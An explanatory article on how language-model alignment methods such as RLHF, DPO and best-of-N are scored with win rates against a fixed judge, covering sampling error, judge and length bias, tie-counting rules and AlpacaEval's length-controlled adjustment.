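# Win rates against a fixed judge: how alignment methods are scored, and how far the scores can be trusted on small prompt sets

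## Alignment methods, judges and win rates: the background

An alignment method is a procedure meant to bring a language model's answers closer to what people prefer. Some methods train the model further, and others leave it unchanged and work while it answers. Researchers who propose a new method usually support it with a win rate. They collect the model's answers to a set of prompts it has not trained on (the prompt set) and pair each with an answer to the same prompt from a fixed opponent, which may be another model or a text stored beforehand. A judge, nowadays mostly another language model, picks the better answer in each pair. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model's answer, with a tie counting as half a win.

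### Four alignment methods

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This teaches it to continue text fluently, but not to reliably do what a user asks. The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the same kind of training on prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Most other methods start from a model that has been fine-tuned this way. One weakness of imitation, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), is that the training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a slightly odd choice of synonym.

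Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on preferences instead. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}},$$

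where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. Equal rewards mean 50%, and a lead of one unit means 73%. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting point. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model learned to give sensible numbers.

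Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same human choices but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it in 2023. They started from the fact that the RLHF problem has an exact solution on paper, and turned that solution around to express the reward through the language model itself. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

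$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from that starting model. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving an ordinary loss that a developer can minimize directly. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

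Best-of-N selection draws N answers to a prompt, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the language model. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used N = 1,024. Rafailov and colleagues found that gains on dialogue levelled off at about N = 128. The method is strong but takes a lot of compute to run, since it generates N answers for every prompt.

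### Why there is no answer key

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam but not a reply to someone who wants help with their handwriting, because many different replies would be good. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, so a good answer that uses different words scores badly. Stiennon and colleagues trained one summarizer against their reward model and optimized another for ROUGE, and people preferred the summaries from the first.

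Tests with an answer key miss most of what alignment changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that users strongly prefer a chat model to the base model it was trained from, even though the two score almost the same on standard knowledge benchmarks.

The remaining option is to have a rater judge the answers, and raters find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. To compare them, a rater doesn't have to keep a consistent idea of what 7 out of 10 means over hundreds of answers. Much the same seems to be true of model judges. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

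Comparing every model with every other also takes many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs. Comparing each model with the same fixed opponent takes only twenty comparisons per prompt and puts all the models on one scale.

### From paid raters to model judges

In early work, the judges were people. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers to compare their models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training. Length already affected the scores, as the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries and controlling for length lowered their win rate by about five points.

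In 2023 researchers began to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, instead of people to judge outputs. Rafailov and colleagues used it to evaluate DPO, and ran a smaller study with human judges to justify doing so. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 57%.

Model judges appealed to researchers mostly because they saved money and time. Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers $242 to judge a single model on 805 prompts. They estimated that a whole experiment would cost $3,150 and take days with human feedback, compared with $70 and a few hours with simulated feedback. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, the evaluation tool that grew out of this work, 1,000 verdicts cost $300 and take about ten hours with human judges, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with its original GPT-4 judge. Someone developing a method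 may want to test dozens of settings, and most of those tests would be too expensive to run with human judges.

The other argument for a model judge was repeatability. A second group of raters will not reproduce the verdicts of the first, whereas anyone can send the same prompts to the same model. This holds only while the model is available. For *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the Arena-Hard test but found that OpenAI had retired the judge used for the published scores. They re-scored an earlier study's released models with a newer judge, GPT-4.1. The model with only supervised fine-tuning got 26.4%, and every model with preference training on top did worse, including the DPO model at 16.3%. On AlpacaEval the order was reversed. In their own training runs, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate (a version adjusted for answer length) from 6.8% to 19.2%. Qu and colleagues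 kept Arena-Hard out of their main results. The reversal is large, but it has no single clear cause because the two tests use different prompts and different judges.

Four public tests made model judges routine. AlpacaFarm appeared in May 2023 as a cheap simulator for research on human feedback. MT-Bench followed in June, together with the first systematic list of judge biases. AlpacaEval turned the AlpacaFarm prompts into a public leaderboard, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added an adjustment for response length. Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced Arena-Hard in June 2024 in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They used a language model to pick hard prompts from 200,000 that real users had typed.

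| Test | Prompts | Judge | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm | 805 | 13 simulated annotators | text-davinci-003 |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 | often none (scores from 1 to 10) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | an early GPT-4 |

Scoring with model judges spread fast. According to Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (the family of methods around DPO) report results from AlpacaEval only. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation more broadly. The share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people. Papers with a model judge were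 somewhat more likely than others to report human evaluation as well, so judges have not simply replaced human raters. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that model judges are cheaper but argues that their verdicts should supplement human ratings instead of replacing them.

One reason for the demand is the number of methods to test. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes a "zoo" of DPO variants that often differ by a one-line change. Papers on new methods still use AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates as evidence, including *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), *AdaDPO* (2026) and the work of Qu and colleagues.

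### Random error and judge bias

A set of a hundred prompts is a sample of all the prompts that users might send. Its win rate is used to estimate the win rate across all of them, and a different hundred would have given a somewhat different estimate.

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about 5. Roughly 70% of such runs end with between 45 and 55 heads, and more than 95% end with between 40 and 60. A win rate on 100 prompts varies in much the same way when the two sides are about equally good. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the one that unlimited prompts would give, is about 5 percentage points.

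A confidence interval is a range around the measured value, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so 58 wins in 100 give a range from 48% to 68%. The 95% means that if many researchers repeated the experiment with fresh prompts and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. The range from 48% to 68% includes 50%, so 58 wins in 100 are still compatible with two equally good sides.

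Published results do fall in this range. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that human evaluators preferred its method's summaries to human-written ones 51.0 ± 5.0% of the time, and to the strongest baseline's summaries 57.0 ± 5.0% of the time. Those margins match one standard error on 100 comparisons. The first result is consistent with no preference. The second leans towards the new method, but two standard errors below 57% is 47%, so it is not conclusive.

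Adding prompts makes a win rate more precise, but halving its standard error takes four times as many. Even the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard may be too few to distinguish two similar methods. On that benchmark, *AdaDPO* reports win rates of 42.9% for DPO (95% interval 41.1–44.6%) and 41.5% for its own variant (39.7–43.1%), and rightly does not claim that either is better.

Using more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't reduce judge bias, which is a judge's consistent departure from human preference in one direction. Suppose people would split evenly between two models, but the judge favors long answers and one model writes longer ones, so that over unlimited prompts the judge would prefer that model 56% of the time. With 100 prompts, the confidence interval is about 20 points wide and will probably include 50%. With 10,000 prompts, it is only about 2 points wide and centered near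 56%. The larger experiment measures the judge's preference more precisely, but it is more likely to mislead readers into thinking that people prefer the model with longer answers.

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked both people and GPT-4 to choose between summaries from DPO and PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise, so the added request changed which method came out ahead. With 272 human responses, some of the gap between GPT-4 and people may be luck. But Rafailov and colleagues had added the request because GPT-4, without it, favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

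## How a win rate is computed, step by step

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes two alignment methods that need no further training and tests both with win rates on 100 prompts per dataset. The experiment includes all the usual steps, so it is a useful running example.

Both methods start like best-of-N selection, by drawing 64 answers to a prompt from a base model, LLaMA3-SFT. It has 8 billion parameters and has had only supervised fine-tuning. Hosseini and colleagues then use a preference model, a network that takes two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Best-of-N would instead give each answer its own score, but they argue that single scores cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

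Hosseini and colleagues' first method, Best-of-Nash, runs the preference model on every pair of answers. It then finds a lottery over the 64 answers that no single answer would beat more than half the time. This lottery is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an answer and the preferred answer wins. With three answers in a perfect cycle, the lottery gives each a one-third chance. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, which happened in 73.8% of the samples they checked. Their second method, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the same lottery through repeated small adjustments and needs less computing time when there are many answers.

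| Prompt set | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLDR (summarization) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

In each case, the opponent is a reference answer from the dataset and the judge is the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Much of the gain doesn't depend on the lottery, since a simpler rule that picks the answer with the highest average chance of beating the other 63 reached 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%. In a separate HelpSteer2 experiment with 128 answers per prompt, the base model scored 47.0%, ordinary best-of-N 64.0% and Best-of-Nash 68.0%. The way these rates are computed doesn't show whether gaps of this size exceed the sampling error of 100 prompts.

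### Prompts and answers

Hosseini and colleagues needed test prompts that none of the compared models had trained on, which limited their comparisons. They wanted to include LLaMA3-DPO, a version of their base model trained with DPO, but its training data included HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. So they compared it with their own two methods only on TLDR, where both methods roughly matched it.

Researchers often use only part of a prompt set, because every prompt costs money to judge. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from each dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the first 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, by ID. A random subset would be safer, because the AlpacaEval prompts come from five older collections. If the file keeps each collection together, the first 200 will include too many prompts from some collections and none from others.

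Next, each model answers every prompt. The main setting is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token (a word or piece of a word). At 1, it draws each token according to its learned probabilities. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses a temperature of 0.7 but allows only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 10%, which in practice leaves little randomness. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001. Methods that choose among many answers need the answers to differ, and Hosseini and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the comparison with ordinary best-of-N.

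When a model's answers are sampled at random, its win rate depends partly on which answers it happened to give. One way to reduce this effect is to sample several answers per prompt and average the results. Hosseini and colleagues probably did something like this, because their win rate of 62.9% is not a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 100 prompts, one answer per prompt and ties counted as half a win.

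The length limit also matters, because a low limit cuts off long answers. AlpacaFarm allowed 300 tokens. AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000 and regenerated the opponent's answers without the old limit, so results from the two are not comparable, according to its documentation. Even with the 4,096 tokens that Tsai and colleagues allowed, about 5% of the answers from their best Llama model reached or nearly reached the limit, and some of these were cut short.

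### The opponent

One natural opponent for a tuned model is the same model before tuning. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this comparison. A win rate of 50% then means the judge favored neither version overall. The win rate measures how much the training helped, not whether the tuned model is good.

A dataset's own reference answers don't have to be generated, but their quality varies between datasets. The base model in the running example has a win rate of 62.9% on TLDR and 23.9% on UltraFeedback. Both the tasks and the reference answers differ, so this gap doesn't show that the model summarizes better than it follows instructions. UltraFeedback's answers come from a pool of seventeen models that includes GPT-4, so some of them are probably hard for a small model to beat.

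Public tests such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each compare every model's answers with stored answers from one strong outside model. As newer models improve, this baseline becomes too weak to be useful. AlpacaEval's first baseline, text-davinci-003, lost to GPT-4 on about 95% of prompts, which left little room to measure models better than GPT-4.

Tsai and colleagues show how much the choice of opponent matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several ways and compared each version with two opponents on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, always with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4-0613 is older and weaker than GPT-4o.

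| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Win rate against GPT-4-0613 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | 35.5% | 62.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| DPO | 37.6% | 54.1% |

The untrained version gains 27 points when the opponent changes. The order of the two training methods also reverses, with DPO 2 points ahead against GPT-4o but 9 points behind against GPT-4-0613. The 2-point lead could easily be luck, and Tsai and colleagues trained each model only once. But the 11-point swing is large for 805 prompts, and the models and the judge stayed the same.

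The gaps between methods depend on the opponent, even when the ranking doesn't change. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and a new method raises a model's reward by one unit. Against an opponent as good as the original model, the win rate rises from 50% to 73%. Against an opponent two units weaker, it rises from 88% to 95%. A paper would therefore report the same improvement as 23 points with the first opponent and 7 points with the second.

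### The judge's instructions

The judge in the running example receives the user's prompt and two answers labelled A and B. It is instructed to pick the answer that better follows the user's request and is more helpful, correct, coherent and suitably detailed, without being swayed by length, order or style. It may reply only with A or B, so it cannot declare a tie. Hosseini and colleagues ran it at temperature 0 to make its verdicts as repeatable as possible.

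Other studies set up the same task differently. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts. The judge can declare a tie and gives a short reason for its choice, and its input may also include a reference answer as context. Such details can decide a comparison, as the added request about conciseness did in the DPO paper.

Researchers also need a rule for when the judge replies in the wrong format. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, repeats the request once and records a tie if the second reply also fails. AlpacaEval's software records a missing value instead. The choice makes little difference if failures are rare, but recording many of them as ties pulls the win rate towards 50%.

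### Asking in both orders

Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so a fair test varies which model's answer comes first. AlpacaEval randomizes the order for each prompt, and *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* alternates it. A preference for the first position then helps the tested model about as often as it hurts, and neither method needs extra judge calls.

Hosseini and colleagues run the judge twice on each pair of answers, swapping their order the second time. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and otherwise the result is a draw, worth 0.5. *LaoBench* also runs both orders but averages the two results. If the judge can only reply A or B, the two rules give the same score, because a win and a loss average to 0.5. The scores can differ if the judge can also declare a tie. A win and a tie average to 0.75, but the first rule counts them as a draw.

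Running both orders makes the win rate less noisy but doesn't change its average. Suppose that on 30 of 100 prompts the judge picks whichever answer comes first. With both orders, these prompts become 30 draws, worth exactly 15 wins. With a random order, each becomes a coin toss. They still yield 15 wins on average, but a single run will typically be off by two or three.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* also reports a version with two judges, in which a model wins only if both judges pick it in both orders. Requiring all four verdicts to agree produces more draws, and each draw counts as half a win, so this version will tend to give win rates closer to 50% than a plain average of the four verdicts.

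### Four ways to count a tie

Suppose a judge compares a model with its opponent on ten prompts, in both orders, and can only reply A or B.

| Prompts | Tested model shown first | Tested model shown second | Combined result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | win | win | win |
| 5–7 | win | loss | tie |
| 8 | loss | win | tie |
| 9–10 | loss | loss | loss |

This makes 4 wins, 4 ties and 2 losses. The same verdicts support very different win rates:

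| Rule | Calculation | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count a tie as half a win | (4 + 2) / 10 | 60% |
| Drop ties | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Count wins and ties | (4 + 4) / 10 | 80% |
| Count only wins | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Use only the first order | 7 / 10 | 70% |
| Use only the second order | 5 / 10 | 50% |

With W wins, T ties and L losses on n prompts, the usual half-tie rule is

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{W + T/2}{n}.$$

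Dropping ties instead of counting them as half gives a win rate of W/(W + L). Both rules agree on which side is ahead, but dropping ties multiplies the distance from 50% by n/(W + L). In the example, 40% of prompts end in ties, so the factor is 10/6, and a paper that drops ties would report a win rate of 67% where one that counts them as half would report 60%.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses a version of the dropping rule, discarding every pair on which the judge's verdict changes with the order. The result describes only the prompts on which the judge was consistent. A researcher may want that number, but it isn't an estimate for all prompts.

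*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) reports a win-or-tie rate, the share of prompts on which the judge rates an answer at least as good as a reference answer. On this measure, 50% no longer means that the two sides are equal, because if a judge declared a tie on every prompt, both sides would score 100%.

These rules matter because ties can be very common. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used a much smaller base model, Qwen3-0.6B, and added a version of it fine-tuned with Nash-MD, a training method built on the same kind of game. They published the wins, draws and losses on HelpSteer2, which are enough to calculate the other rates.

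| Method | Win | Draw | Loss | Half-tie rule | Draws dropped | Win or draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% | 22.5% | 55.3% |
| Nash-MD (fine-tuned) | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% | 31.1% | 69.0% |
| Best-of-Nash | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 72.0% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 33.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 52.0% | 53.2% | 71.0% |

Best-of-Nash leads the fine-tuned model by 9 points under the half-tie rule, by 20 when draws are dropped, and by 3 when a draw counts as a win. The two new methods swap ranks in the last column, where they are one point apart. Hosseini and colleagues point out that fine-tuning mostly turned losses into draws. When only wins count, the fine-tuned model scores just one point higher than the base model.

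The judge in the running example couldn't declare a tie, so every draw comes from a verdict that changed with the order of the answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ties on pairs where people have no clear preference from ties on pairs where people agree which answer is better. A tie is the right verdict in the first case, but in the second the judge has missed a difference that people can see. Some of the draws here may be between equally good answers. In others, the order may have affected the verdict more than a real difference in quality did, and we can't tell which are which from the verdicts alone.

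Human raters declare ties too, more often in close contests. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. Dropping ties makes close contests look more decisive than they are. At the 10th percentile of pairs, the estimated margin was 0.133 with ties dropped and 0.105 with ties counted as half.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

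A judge that replies with one letter also assigns a probability to each letter it could have given. If it puts 70% on the tested model's answer and 30% on the opponent's, a hard verdict counts as a win, worth 1, while AlpacaEval 2.0 records 0.7. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so close calls move it away from 50% less than clear ones do.

The two versions can put different models ahead. Suppose that on six of ten prompts the judge gives the tested model a 55% chance of being better, and on the other four a 10% chance. The hard win rate is 60%, but the average probability is (6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.10) / 10, or 37%. The average is lower because the judge only slightly favors the tested model on the six prompts and strongly favors the other model on the four. Both figures are called win rate, so a paper should say which one it reports. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference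 Alignment* (2026) gives both for AlpacaEval 2.0 and calls the hard version the discrete win rate.

A judge can also express degrees of preference in words. In *Before the Action* (2026), the judge chooses among five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. These count as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The spacing is a convention, since the verdicts don't establish that a significant win is exactly twice as far above a tie as an ordinary one.

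### AlpacaEval 2.0 and its adjustment for length

The standard AlpacaEval 2.0 protocol combines several of these choices:

1. The tested model answers 805 fixed prompts.
2. The software pairs each answer with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo, in the version *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) identifies as gpt-4-1106-preview.
3. It puts the two answers in a random order. The prompt determines the order, so all tested models face the same one.
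4. A GPT-4 Turbo judge replies with a single token, and the software turns its probabilities into a number between 0 and 1. Identical answers get 0.5.
5. The average over the 805 prompts is the raw win rate.

The opponent scores exactly 50% against its own stored answers, and swapping the two sides turns a 30% win rate into a 70% win rate.

A model can easily raise its raw win rate by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers under two different instructions with its own standard answers. The model scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate what the score would have been if both answers had been equally long.

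To do this, the software fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a probability from several factors. For a tested model $m$, opponent $b$ and prompt $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

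The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside the brackets are three terms:

- The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the tested model's general advantage over the opponent.
- The length term depends on the difference between the answers' lengths, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$ across prompts. The tanh function levels off, so that an answer five times too long gets little more credit than one three times too long. The weight $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affected the verdicts for this model.
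- The prompt term allows for prompts of different difficulty. $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for the opponent, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ how much this matters for the tested model.

The software estimates the prompt difficulties once, from many models on the leaderboard together. It then fits the remaining weights separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the adjusted win rate, it sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every prompt and takes the average:

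$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100\cdot\frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big).$$

Suppose the model and prompt terms add up to −0.5 on one prompt, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1.05. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8. The total is then 0.3, which gives a predicted win probability of 57%. Without the length term the probability is 38%, so the regression attributes this model's lead to its longer answer.

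The adjustment can change a model's score substantially. On the March 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4-0613 averaged 1,140 characters, compared with the opponent's 2,049, and its score rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A tuned Mistral model that averaged 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The 19-point gap between the two models disappeared. The adjustment also narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed instructions to 41.9–51.6%.

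A regression of this kind can itself be gamed. Someone could cut all but a model's best answers down to a few characters, and the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When the developers tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

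The length-controlled score is a prediction of the win rate at equal length, because the judge never compares answers of equal length. As *Pinned and Still Unstable* notes, the adjustment changes the overall win rate but none of the individual verdicts. It also doesn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's adjusted score varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of that variation could reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer may leave out something useful.

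In results from Tsai and colleagues, the length adjustment raised their DPO model's win rate against GPT-4-0613 from 54.1% to 66.4% and lowered the supervised model's from 63.4% to 50.9%, which reversed their order. The two models' answers were similar in average length, at 2,173 and 2,417 characters, so it is hard to see why controlling for length should move the scores so far in opposite directions. Showing the raw and adjusted scores side by side at least lets readers see such cases.

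### Why numbers from different set-ups are not comparable

Changing the judge changes the scores even if everything else stays fixed. In a small experiment in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, three models judged the same systems against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Judge | Score of Claude 3 Opus | Score of Mistral Large | Score of GPT-4-0613 | Score of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
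| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but GPT-4-0613's score ranges from 20.5% to 34.3% depending on the judge. This 14-point spread is larger than the gain of about 10 points that Hosseini and colleagues report on TLDR. If one paper used Claude 3 Opus as its judge and another used Mistral Large, a reader comparing their figures could mistake the difference between the judges for progress.

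Win rates reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Tsai and colleagues used the AlpacaEval prompts and software, but with GPT-4o as the judge and their own choice of opponents. They warn that their scores are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers. The published evidence that AlpacaEval rankings resemble human ones also applies to the default judge and opponent, so it may not apply to their setup.

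The length-control regression can partly correct for a change of opponent. Once it has weights for every model on the leaderboard, it can predict the win rate of any model against any other. But these predictions come from a simple formula and apply to one judge and one set of prompts, so they can't convert a score from one judge to another.

It makes sense to compare win rates within a single study that uses the same prompts, opponent, judge and tie rule for every method. But the comparison doesn't establish which method would win head to head. If preferences run in cycles, one method might beat the reference answers more often than another and still lose to that other method. This matters for the running example because Hosseini and colleagues designed their methods for cyclic preferences. They prove a limit on how badly the methods can lose to the strongest possible challenger, given a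 good enough preference model and base model, but their experiments measure win rates against one fixed reference answer per prompt.

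## What a win rate estimates, and what makes a judge an oracle

The 68.8% that Hosseini and colleagues report for Best-of-Nash on HelpSteer2 estimates an average of preference probabilities over all prompts of that kind:

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim q(y_0\mid x)}\big[\,P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\,\big].$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over something that varies, and the formula has four parts:

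- $p(x)$ fixes which prompts count and how much. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on requests for advice and 30% on coding problems. Its win rate is 54% if four prompts in five ask for advice, but 45% if the two kinds are equally common.
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the tested model together with its settings. The same network at another temperature, or with another length limit, is a different model for this purpose.
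- $q(y_0\mid x)$ is the opponent. If the opponent is one stored answer per prompt, as on AlpacaEval, the win rate describes a contest with those particular answers and not with everything their author might have written.
- $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer $y$ to the opponent's answer $y_0$. It depends on the judge, its instructions and the rules for ties and answer order.

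Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that a researcher can choose the first three freely. The fourth depends on where the preferences come from.

For a group of people, $P$ is the share who would pick the tested model's answer. A judge that gives one fixed verdict per pair can only produce 0, ½ or 1, which can distort the win rate even if the judge always picks the answer most people prefer. If, on every prompt, 60% of people prefer the tested model's answer, the win rate among people is 60%, but such a judge would give 100%.

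### Why a win rate and not some other score

Researchers also use the same preference data to compute other scores, such as the average reward of a model's answers or its ranking accuracy, which is the share of stored pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for a score to properly reflect the data.

The first, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one fixed answer. The score must then equal $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer and $h$ is some strictly increasing function, so the score must rise whenever $P$ does.

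Prevalence-consistency, the second condition, requires the score to weight everything by how often it occurs. If a model answers like model 1 a random 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its score must be 0.3 times model 1's score plus 0.7 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a score meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

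$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\,\big].$$

The proof treats any evaluation as a mixture of single cases, each with one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer. The second condition makes the score a sum over these cases, weighted by their probabilities, and the first makes each case's score $h(P)$. Conversely, the formula meets both conditions because it is a plain average. If $h(P) = P$, the result is the ordinary win rate.

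Ranking accuracy fails the second condition. The stored pairs may contain answers that the model would almost never write, so a model could rank them all correctly and still write bad answers. The DPO training loss has the same weakness, and Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss can improve while the win rate gets worse. They suggest this is why developers often get better results by stopping DPO training early, or by choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

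The claim that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter applies only to evaluations based solely on preference data. Fact-checks and safety tests use other information, so the theorem doesn't count against them. The result also depends heavily on the second condition, which requires plain averaging from the start. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rare, very bad answers could reasonably violate this condition by scoring a model on its worst category of prompts.

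Even among win rates, the choice of $h$ can change the ranking. Suppose model 1 has a 50% chance of winning on every prompt, while model 2 has a 90% chance on half the prompts and a 15% chance on the rest. Model 2 has the higher ordinary win rate, at 52.5%. If $h$ is the logarithm, model 1 scores higher, because the logarithm penalizes low chances more heavily.

The theorem also holds for any source of preferences, any prompts and any opponent. It therefore supports a judge's win rate as a summary of that judge's preferences, but it gives no reason to think that people share them. It also gives no basis for choosing between homework questions and medical ones as test prompts, or between a weak model and a strong one as the opponent.

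### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

The choice of opponent would matter less if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, in which they depend only on differences in reward. Under this model, odds multiply. If people prefer A to B with probability 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B to C with probability 70% (2.33 to 1), they must prefer A to C with odds of 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. A real group of people might prefer A to C only 65% of the time, or might prefer C to A.

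Leaderboards often express these rewards as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means 64% and a lead of 400 means 91%.

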